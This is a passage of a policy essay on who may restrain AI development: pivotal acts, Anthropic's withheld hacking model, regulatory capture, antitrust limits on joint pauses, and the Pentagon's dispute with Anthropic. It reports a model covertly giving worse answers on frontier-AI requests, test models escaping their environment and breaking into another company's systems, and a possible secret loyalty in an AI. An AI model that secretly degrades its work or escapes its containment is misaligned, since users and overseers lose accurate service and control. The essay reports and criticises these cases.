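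Much of this disagreement is about time. Say that everyone else's projects together carry a yearly risk r of catastrophe, that a legitimate process would take n years to stop them, and that the company's own act has a probability q of causing a catastrophe. Acting at once is then the safer choice only if

q < 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the annual risk r is 10%, a process that takes three years gives a threshold of about 27%. If it takes twenty years, the threshold is about 88%, so even a very dangerous act would look worthwhile. Yudkowsky reasons similarly when he writes that he would accept a system that performed the act with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Critch expects the number of years, n, to be smaller, and thinks that intending to perform the act raises r in every year before it.

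The inequality is seriously flawed as a guide to action because the company would estimate q itself, with the bias in its own favour that Karnofsky warned about. A secret loyalty in the AI could make even an honest estimate badly wrong. One defender of pivotal acts replied that a company with a trustworthy AI could ask it, and the AI would talk the staff out of a bad plan. That assumes the AI is trustworthy, which is the point in dispute. The inequality also covers only catastrophes, and leaves out what the company might do with its power after a success.

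The company would also have to reach every target. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges, even though its makers, probably two states, had detailed knowledge of the single type of equipment it targeted. A much more capable AI might do better, but a pivotal act that missed a tenth of the world's AI projects would fail, and the remaining developers would be frightened and in a hurry.

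Yudkowsky's argument works against half-measures, but it doesn't show that the company that gets there first is the right one to act. Critch's case against the intention holds even if Yudkowsky is right about the danger. Critch's alternative is weaker, because it depends on evidence convincing outsiders and on their acting in time. In 2026 a company did demonstrate a surprising ability, and the US government took notice within weeks.

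### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a dangerous ability to hack, and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Attackers could use such a model as easily as defenders, so Anthropic gave selected defenders access first. Withholding a dangerous ability is far milder than disabling other people's computers, but here too a private company decides who may have that ability.

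Eleven partners received access at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which competes with Anthropic in frontier AI. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic and, for most of them, might affect over 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were reportedly among the recipients.

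This criterion is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible while giving access to only a few users. It favours big organisations, though a small hospital still benefits when its software supplier gets access. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, although Anthropic acknowledged that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play". He noted that a security company, Aisle, had replicated the findings with older, cheaper, public models. If so, withholding Mythos kept less from attackers than the publicity suggested. But Schneier also said that turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than finding it, that the new models could do this without human help, and that those who were alarmed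 were right about the underlying problem. On that view, Mythos had abilities worth withholding, though perhaps not for long.

Access to Mythos was also commercially valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted it. A security firm with access may find flaws and build products that its competitors cannot match, so an AI company that chooses which firms get access also influences which ones succeed in the market. OpenAI vets security researchers in a similar way. Anthropic and OpenAI can both keep a dangerous ability from the public and charge selected users for it.

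The White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relied on Bloomberg's account of an anonymous official. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new participants with the government. The larger expansion in June followed several weeks of such talks. Later that month the government ordered newer versions offline. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview while ENISA lost it. This partly supports Critch's prediction that a demonstration would bring in outsiders,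 but the result was one government bargaining with one company, a much narrower process than he had in mind.

### Secretly weaker answers

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. If a user asked for risky help with hacking or biology, a weaker model answered and the user saw a notice. But Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page safety document that Fable would give deliberately worse answers to requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the methods, which included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

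*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called this "secret sabotage" and said it supported the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Howard, the critic of licensing, objected that Anthropic kept using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. This is the same exemption that company A had, except that here the company granted it to itself.

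Anthropic apologised within a day and made the limits visible, but it did not lift them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic defended the limits on the grounds that its terms forbid customers to build competing models with Claude and that it did not want foreign adversaries to catch up with the United States. Nobody lost any data or hardware, and the affected developers could use other companies' models. Still, a leading developer had covertly hindered others' work, and it lost trust even among safety experts who usually took its side, much as Critch would have predicted. Outsiders knew what to protest about because Anthropic had disclosed the limits in writing.

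### Mandate, review and removal

Since October 2026, organisations and individuals have been able to apply for access under published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit |
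| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing attack tools | 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on power grids and other critical systems | 25 |

Applicants can now see what evidence they need, which is an improvement on two months of lobbying. The US government helps review every application for the Specialized tier. A refused applicant may reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but the rules offer no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

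In a working democracy, a public agency that refused a licence would act under a law that the legislature had passed and could amend. A court could demand the agency's reasons and overturn its decision, and voters could eventually replace the people who appointed its head. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, but the people the company has refused have no say in that. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* makes this objection to the conditions Anthropic attaches to military use of its models. It argues that an unelected leadership with no constitutional mandate should not set such conditions, however sensible they are.

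A company may decline to sell a dangerous product, and the public usually wants it to. This defence of private control is convincing as long as customers can manage without the product or buy it elsewhere. A security firm that Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Such competition would free refused applicants from Anthropic's judgement, but it would also give attackers what Anthropic had been keeping from them. Competition therefore makes private control harder to abuse but also less effective as a protection. A pivotal act would remove competition as a check, because there would be no other supplier.

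A company can make each refusal matter less. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a repair or a security alert. Customers then get much of the benefit without being able to ask for an attack, and fewer of them need Anthropic's trust.

Public enforcers don't always have a mandate or submit to review either. The White House's objection to the wider release became known through an unnamed official, and no published order existed for anyone to challenge in court. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that when a government regulates through its contracts, the agency that negotiates them gains a huge amount of power. In April, Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body of public and private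 organisations might be the ideal home for large security projects like Glasswing. The company still vets the users of its newest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, while the public gets the same underlying model with safeguards, under the name Fable.

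## Would established companies use safety rules to shut out competitors?

A company that asks the government to stop careless developers avoids most of the objections to a pivotal act, because a public body makes the decision. But the company can still profit from that decision. If a safety rule costs competitors more than it costs the company, the company may end up with fewer competitors, whether or not that was its motive. Economists have studied this effect in other industries since at least the 1970s.

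### Three ideas from economics

Discussions of regulatory capture usually start with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and campaign money. Customers seldom resist, because a rule that keeps out new firms may be worth millions to each existing firm while costing each customer a few dollars. Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

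Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a rule that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'. A company that tries to ruin a rival by cutting prices loses money now and can only hope to earn it back later. If it raises the rival's costs instead, the rival has to charge more or sell less, and the company gains at once, even if the rival stays in business. The company profits from the rule if the price it can charge for its current output rises by more than its own cost per unit. They mention lobbying for regulations that disadvantage rivals as one method.

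In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists want the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want it because they would then be the only sellers on Sundays. A politician can cite the Baptists' reasons in public and please both groups, even if the groups never meet. In AI, people who fear a catastrophe make the moral case for safety rules and companies that could gain from the rules lobby for them, though sometimes the same chief executive does both.

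The ban on Sunday liquor sales may still reduce drunkenness, no matter who profits from it. Similarly, a safety rule isn't necessarily bad because a company profits from it, but the profit is a good reason to read the rule's wording closely.

### A $10 million rule

Suppose a safety rule costs every developer it covers $10 million a year in tests, paperwork and outside evaluators. The table shows what share of their revenue four imaginary developers would spend on this, depending on whom the rule covers.

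| Developer | Yearly revenue | Everyone | Only revenue over $500 million | Only frontier-scale training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with small models | $20 million | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Start-up training a frontier model | $20 million | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Mid-sized frontier developer | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Giant | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

If the rule covers everyone, a start-up that would have made a $4 million profit must spend $10 million on compliance, so it loses $6 million and closes. If half of its customers move to the giant and bring $10 million in sales, the giant gains $4 million at a 40% profit margin. But the giant has also spent $10 million on compliance, so three such start-ups would have to close before it came out ahead. The competitors it worries about most can afford the $10 million as easily as it can.

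A fixed cost therefore does little to shut out a strong rival. A rule requiring something the rival cannot do at all would be far more effective. For example, requiring developers to be able to recall their models would exclude any developer that releases open weights, however much it could spend.

The revenue threshold spares both start-ups the cost of the rule, but one of them trains a frontier model and may be the careless developer that prevention is meant to stop. A threshold based on computing power would cover that start-up, but compliance would cost it half its revenue. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for legislators combines the two measures, and its alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover a company with rich investors and few sales. Any threshold also discourages growth just below it. At a 10% profit margin, a company with $499 million in revenue would need another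 $100 million in sales to pay for compliance.

The government could instead pay for the tests. Under ARI's proposal, officials would do most of the testing, which would move much of the fixed cost from developers to taxpayers. A small developer could then face the same standard as a large one.

### What the GDPR did to web companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the EU began enforcing on 25 May 2018, is an example of how a costly rule can affect competition. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used, for instance to sell advertisements or count visitors. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU residents. They tended to keep the biggest ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

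The law probably caused the change, since an earlier version of the study found that websites facing larger penalties dropped more vendors. The increase in concentration came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and Google's and Facebook's companies gained share. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely.

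Their slides give two reasons why large vendors might do better. Large firms have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. In either case, it was the websites that excluded vendors when they chose which ones to keep. Something similar could happen in AI even if the law exempted every small developer. A hospital worried about liability might buy only from a supplier that had passed the government's tests, even if an exempt start-up had a model that was just as good and safe.

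The GDPR result shows that a rule can help the largest firms even if they did not design it to do so. Johnson and his colleagues call the concentration an unintended consequence. The size of the effect in AI is unclear, because frontier developers are fewer and harder to replace than web vendors. California's law on frontier models only took effect in January 2026, so there has been little time to measure its impact on competition.

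### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Amodei (2025) replied to such claims later that month in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. His best evidence was California's SB 53, a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported the exemption and, according to Amodei, proposed an early version of it. He added that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming start-ups, because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

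*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the quarrel resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's hearsay and the company's denial don't establish what Anthropic's aims are.

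Amodei replied that whether a regulation leads to capture depends on what it consists of, and that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing power, but denied that only one or a few companies would be left. Sacks answered that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise.

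Eric Miller, a technology adviser, makes the fullest case for the accusation in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that only rich companies could afford independent tests, that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complex compliance programme, and that restrictions on open models would drive their business users to companies like Anthropic. He compares this to makers of patented medicines writing the approval rules for cheap generic copies. He also objects to controls on chip exports, arguing that they have created a fierce Chinese competitor to the American chip industry, but that effect fits poorly with the claim that the controls protect a monopoly.

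The exemptions address much of Miller's complaint about start-ups, though perhaps not all of it. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute that the $500 million threshold frees them from the burden. Frazier doesn't say why. One possible reason is that big customers write the same requirements into their contracts with start-ups. Another is that start-ups often build on a large developer's open model, which the start-up's exemption doesn't cover.

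The complaint about open models is harder to dismiss. The companies most likely to take business from Anthropic are other large companies, which can afford to comply, and developers of cheap open models, some of whom may be unable to comply. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", and how much room they leave will depend on whether a developer that can't recall its model can still comply. Anthropic has a commercial interest in strict rules on release. That interest is not evidence for or against the claim that some models are too dangerous to release, and Anthropic may be right about that.

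Kahn compares AI with restaurants, where big chains cope more easily with food-safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 places to eat. This is a good counterexample to the claim that all regulation ends in monopoly, but it applies less well to an industry where entry costs billions of dollars and a rule might remove two of the six major companies.

### Who opposed the rules?

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. If these companies had expected such rules to benefit them greatly, they would probably have lobbied for the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after the legislature made many of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Investors in start-ups also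 fought the bill, partly because they feared that Meta would stop releasing the open models on which many start-ups relied. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing, among other things, that small, specialised models outside its thresholds might be just as dangerous.

This counts against the idea that big AI companies had jointly planned to use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. It is weaker evidence about any one company, since a rule can hurt the industry as a whole and still help the company that can most easily comply. Anthropic, which did not release its main models' weights, had less to lose from SB 1047 than Meta did.

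Companies can also capture regulation by keeping the rules weak. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, and 10 influence over academic research. The interviews took place when most of the industry was resisting binding rules. They record opinions about how influence works and do not measure its effect on any law.

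The companies' position has changed since then. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Amodei had gone further in June, asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The fight over SB 1047 is therefore now weaker evidence about the companies' current motives. Their position could have changed because they became more frightened, or because they grew large enough to benefit from the rules.

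AI markets can also become concentrated without safety rules. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, show that parts of the industry were already highly concentrated when there was almost no safety regulation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing, and a few firms dominated important stages of chip production. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that waiting to regulate gives such companies time to entrench their political and market power. They propose regulating the market directly, for example by requiring companies that control a bottleneck to serve all customers on equal terms, or by having the government offer its own computing power. Such measures could accompany a safety rule and offset some of its effect on competition.

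### When careful companies agree to slow down

Companies could also restrict competition by agreeing among themselves, without a safety rule. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they produce or to keep prices up, and companies that agree to slow AI development might be one. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on their next models, largely to avoid losing customers to one another. If they all stop for a year, together they save $40 billion, and their customers have to keep using the old models. The companies save the same amount whether or not the danger that led them to stop was real.

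They also have an honest reason to act together. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks on its own, which no antitrust law forbids. A company would find it harder to sustain a long pause alone. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the laboratories wanted the government to check that everyone had slowed. Also in July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

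On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on a slowdown. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all US subscribers. They argue that the companies made an illegal deal that would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

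Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. They complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. The weak point in their case is whether there was an agreement. It is documented that four executives praised the same idea on the same day, but it is an inference that they promised to act on it, and the subscribers will have to prove it.

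If the companies did make a firm agreement, they could be in serious legal trouble. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm. But they ordinarily condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities triggers a pause by its developer and by others with similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, but also little assurance that any of them will. If the companies each sign a contract with a shared auditor, the pause is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still limits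 another's output. A formal agreement among the companies would be the most reliable option but would carry the most legal risk, because the commitments, notices and penalties needed to enforce it would also be evidence that it exists.

Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American antitrust law. Felstead concedes that a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

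### Waiver, guidance or statute

Amodei had foreseen the problem, and his essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that week that some senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse", and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption.

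The sharpest objection came from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who stressed that he was giving a personal opinion. He said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off all his alarm bells (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The regulation would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let established companies stop competing with each other. The two reinforce each other, because a cartel without barriers to entry soon loses customers to outsiders.

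But a sincere pause needs the same two parts, because if four careful companies stop and a fifth carries on, the fifth overtakes them and the danger remains. Ferguson's suspicion therefore applies equally to good and bad plans, which can only be distinguished by their terms. One useful sign is how a plan affects companies that are behind. In the earlier example, company A led B by three months. A keeps that lead if both stop for the same length of time, but loses it if everyone may work up to a fixed level of capability, because A has to wait at the ceiling until B reaches it three months later. A company that wanted to protect its position would therefore dislike the ceiling. The ceiling does carry a safety risk, though, because more developers end up with models of the highest permitted capability. An agreement meant only to improve safety would also leave prices and the sale of existing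 models to competition, since a pause in training can work without changing either.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which a panel of antitrust experts considered whether such cooperation needs special protection. The panel was no friendlier to an exemption than Ferguson. The most common answer was that existing law could handle genuine cooperation and that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies should balance competition against safety at all, and preferred guidance partly because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one would have considered an exemption. The published answers include no vote count,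 so they are better evidence of the arguments than of the profession's opinion.

The guidance could be a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. This would suit joint testing well. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already on the market, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that legal uncertainty may keep companies from sharing unreleased models. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law already allows more of this work than the argument about a waiver suggests. A letter on testing would let companies identify dangerous models together without letting them agree on how fast to develop new ones. But it would not protect them from private lawsuits, and a joint pause would probably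 need more than a letter.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, and the legislature would decide who has to stop. But the companies could still lobby together over where to set the thresholds. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railways that had campaigned against them and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Supreme Court sided with the railways, holding that competitors may jointly press for legislation even if they intend to harm a rival.

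## Would the power be used against critics and dissidents?

The *Noerr* decision protects companies that lobby for a law, but a company may keep quiet if the officials it criticises can shut it down. An authority with the power to stop developers could punish one for what its leaders say. It could also withhold approval from a model until the model's answers suit the government, or watch researchers and small developers because one of them might be hiding a dangerous project. Courts have recently examined a case of alleged punishment in detail. There is less evidence about the misuse of approval, and arguments for and against surveillance rely mostly on forecasts and the history of other technologies.

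### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The contract terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself) nevertheless gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written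 to address.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

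Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
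| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and the ban on contractors. This was a preliminary injunction, so she had to decide only that Anthropic would probably win. JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* quotes her finding that the government was punishing the company for drawing public scrutiny, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* reports that she also rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

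Her injunction did not cover the designation under Section 4713, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

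### Why Lin ruled against the government

In her final ruling, in August, Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, and his reasons included the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his announcement, Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The two restrictions had been in force for about two years, and nobody in the department had recorded them as a supply chain risk. Lin concluded that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, and she found that it had failed to prove this.

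The measures were also too broad for their stated purpose. Fear of tampered military software might justify keeping Claude out of weapons systems, but it doesn't explain why a housing finance agency had to stop using it.

Anthropic had no chance to answer the factual claims beforehand. The most serious was Michael's written claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. This was wrong, because the company cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government dropped the claim during the litigation and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under-secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself and dated it the first working day after Hegseth announced the result. Two days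 later, on the morning after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to buy its AI from another supplier.

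Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The objection is the government's best argument. An officer who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know it will work, and a restriction that Anthropic considers prudent may look to the officer like a possible failure.

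### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges accepted that argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He added that a dispute over an operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin had taken a milder view of similar incidents. In one, a public health agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

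The outcome depended on how the court read the word "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took it to mean skilful control, which need not involve bad intent. The risk could then lie in "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for preferring a dictionary definition to Congress's own account of the threat.

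The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces their reasoning, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still given it a large contract. Talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and the department acted only after he refused its final terms. The judges agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but they saw no causal link between the two. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

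The two rulings on the statutes can both be right, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The rulings on motive are harder to reconcile. The majority's timeline explains well why the department stopped buying Claude. It explains less well why Trump barred every agency and Hegseth tried to cut contractors off from the company altogether, but the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the procurement exclusion. The insults and the dates are on record, but the claim that officials acted because of Anthropic's speech is an inference, which Lin drew and the majority did not. Henderson didn't need to decide this, because she thought the statute didn't authorise the designation.

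On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

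### A customer's power and a regulator's

The Pentagon was using its procurement power to decide what to buy and what its contractors could build into their products. Nobody ordered Anthropic to stop developing Claude or selling it to the public, and nobody accused the company of risking a catastrophe. The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence about how a government would use a power to stop reckless developers. The export controls that the government used against Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a closer parallel.

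A developer that lost its licence for speaking out would probably have a stronger case than a supplier that lost the government as a customer. American courts give the government extra latitude over the speech of its employees and contractors, because an employer or buyer has to get its work done. Lin refused this latitude on the grounds that the government had gone far beyond managing its contracts. An agency that refuses a licence isn't buying anything, so it could hardly claim the latitude. But the developer would also have more to lose, since a supplier dropped by the Pentagon can find other customers, while a developer without a licence can't sell anywhere in the country.

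"Significant risk of catastrophe" is no more precise than "supply chain risk", and an official could stretch it in the same way. The opacity of AI models makes this easier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded before Lin that the same is true of every other model of this kind. If opacity is enough to make a model a risk, an agency can find a risk in any developer, so it must have another reason for picking one of them. In Anthropic's case, the government said the reason was a lack of trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Distrust may be reasonable, but a company's public criticism is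 among the easiest evidence to cite for it.

Other people may keep quiet long before any court makes a final ruling. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures could discourage professional debate about how AI might go catastrophically wrong. A containment authority would need to hear that debate, because employees are often the first to know when a developer is being careless.

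### Approval and what a model may say

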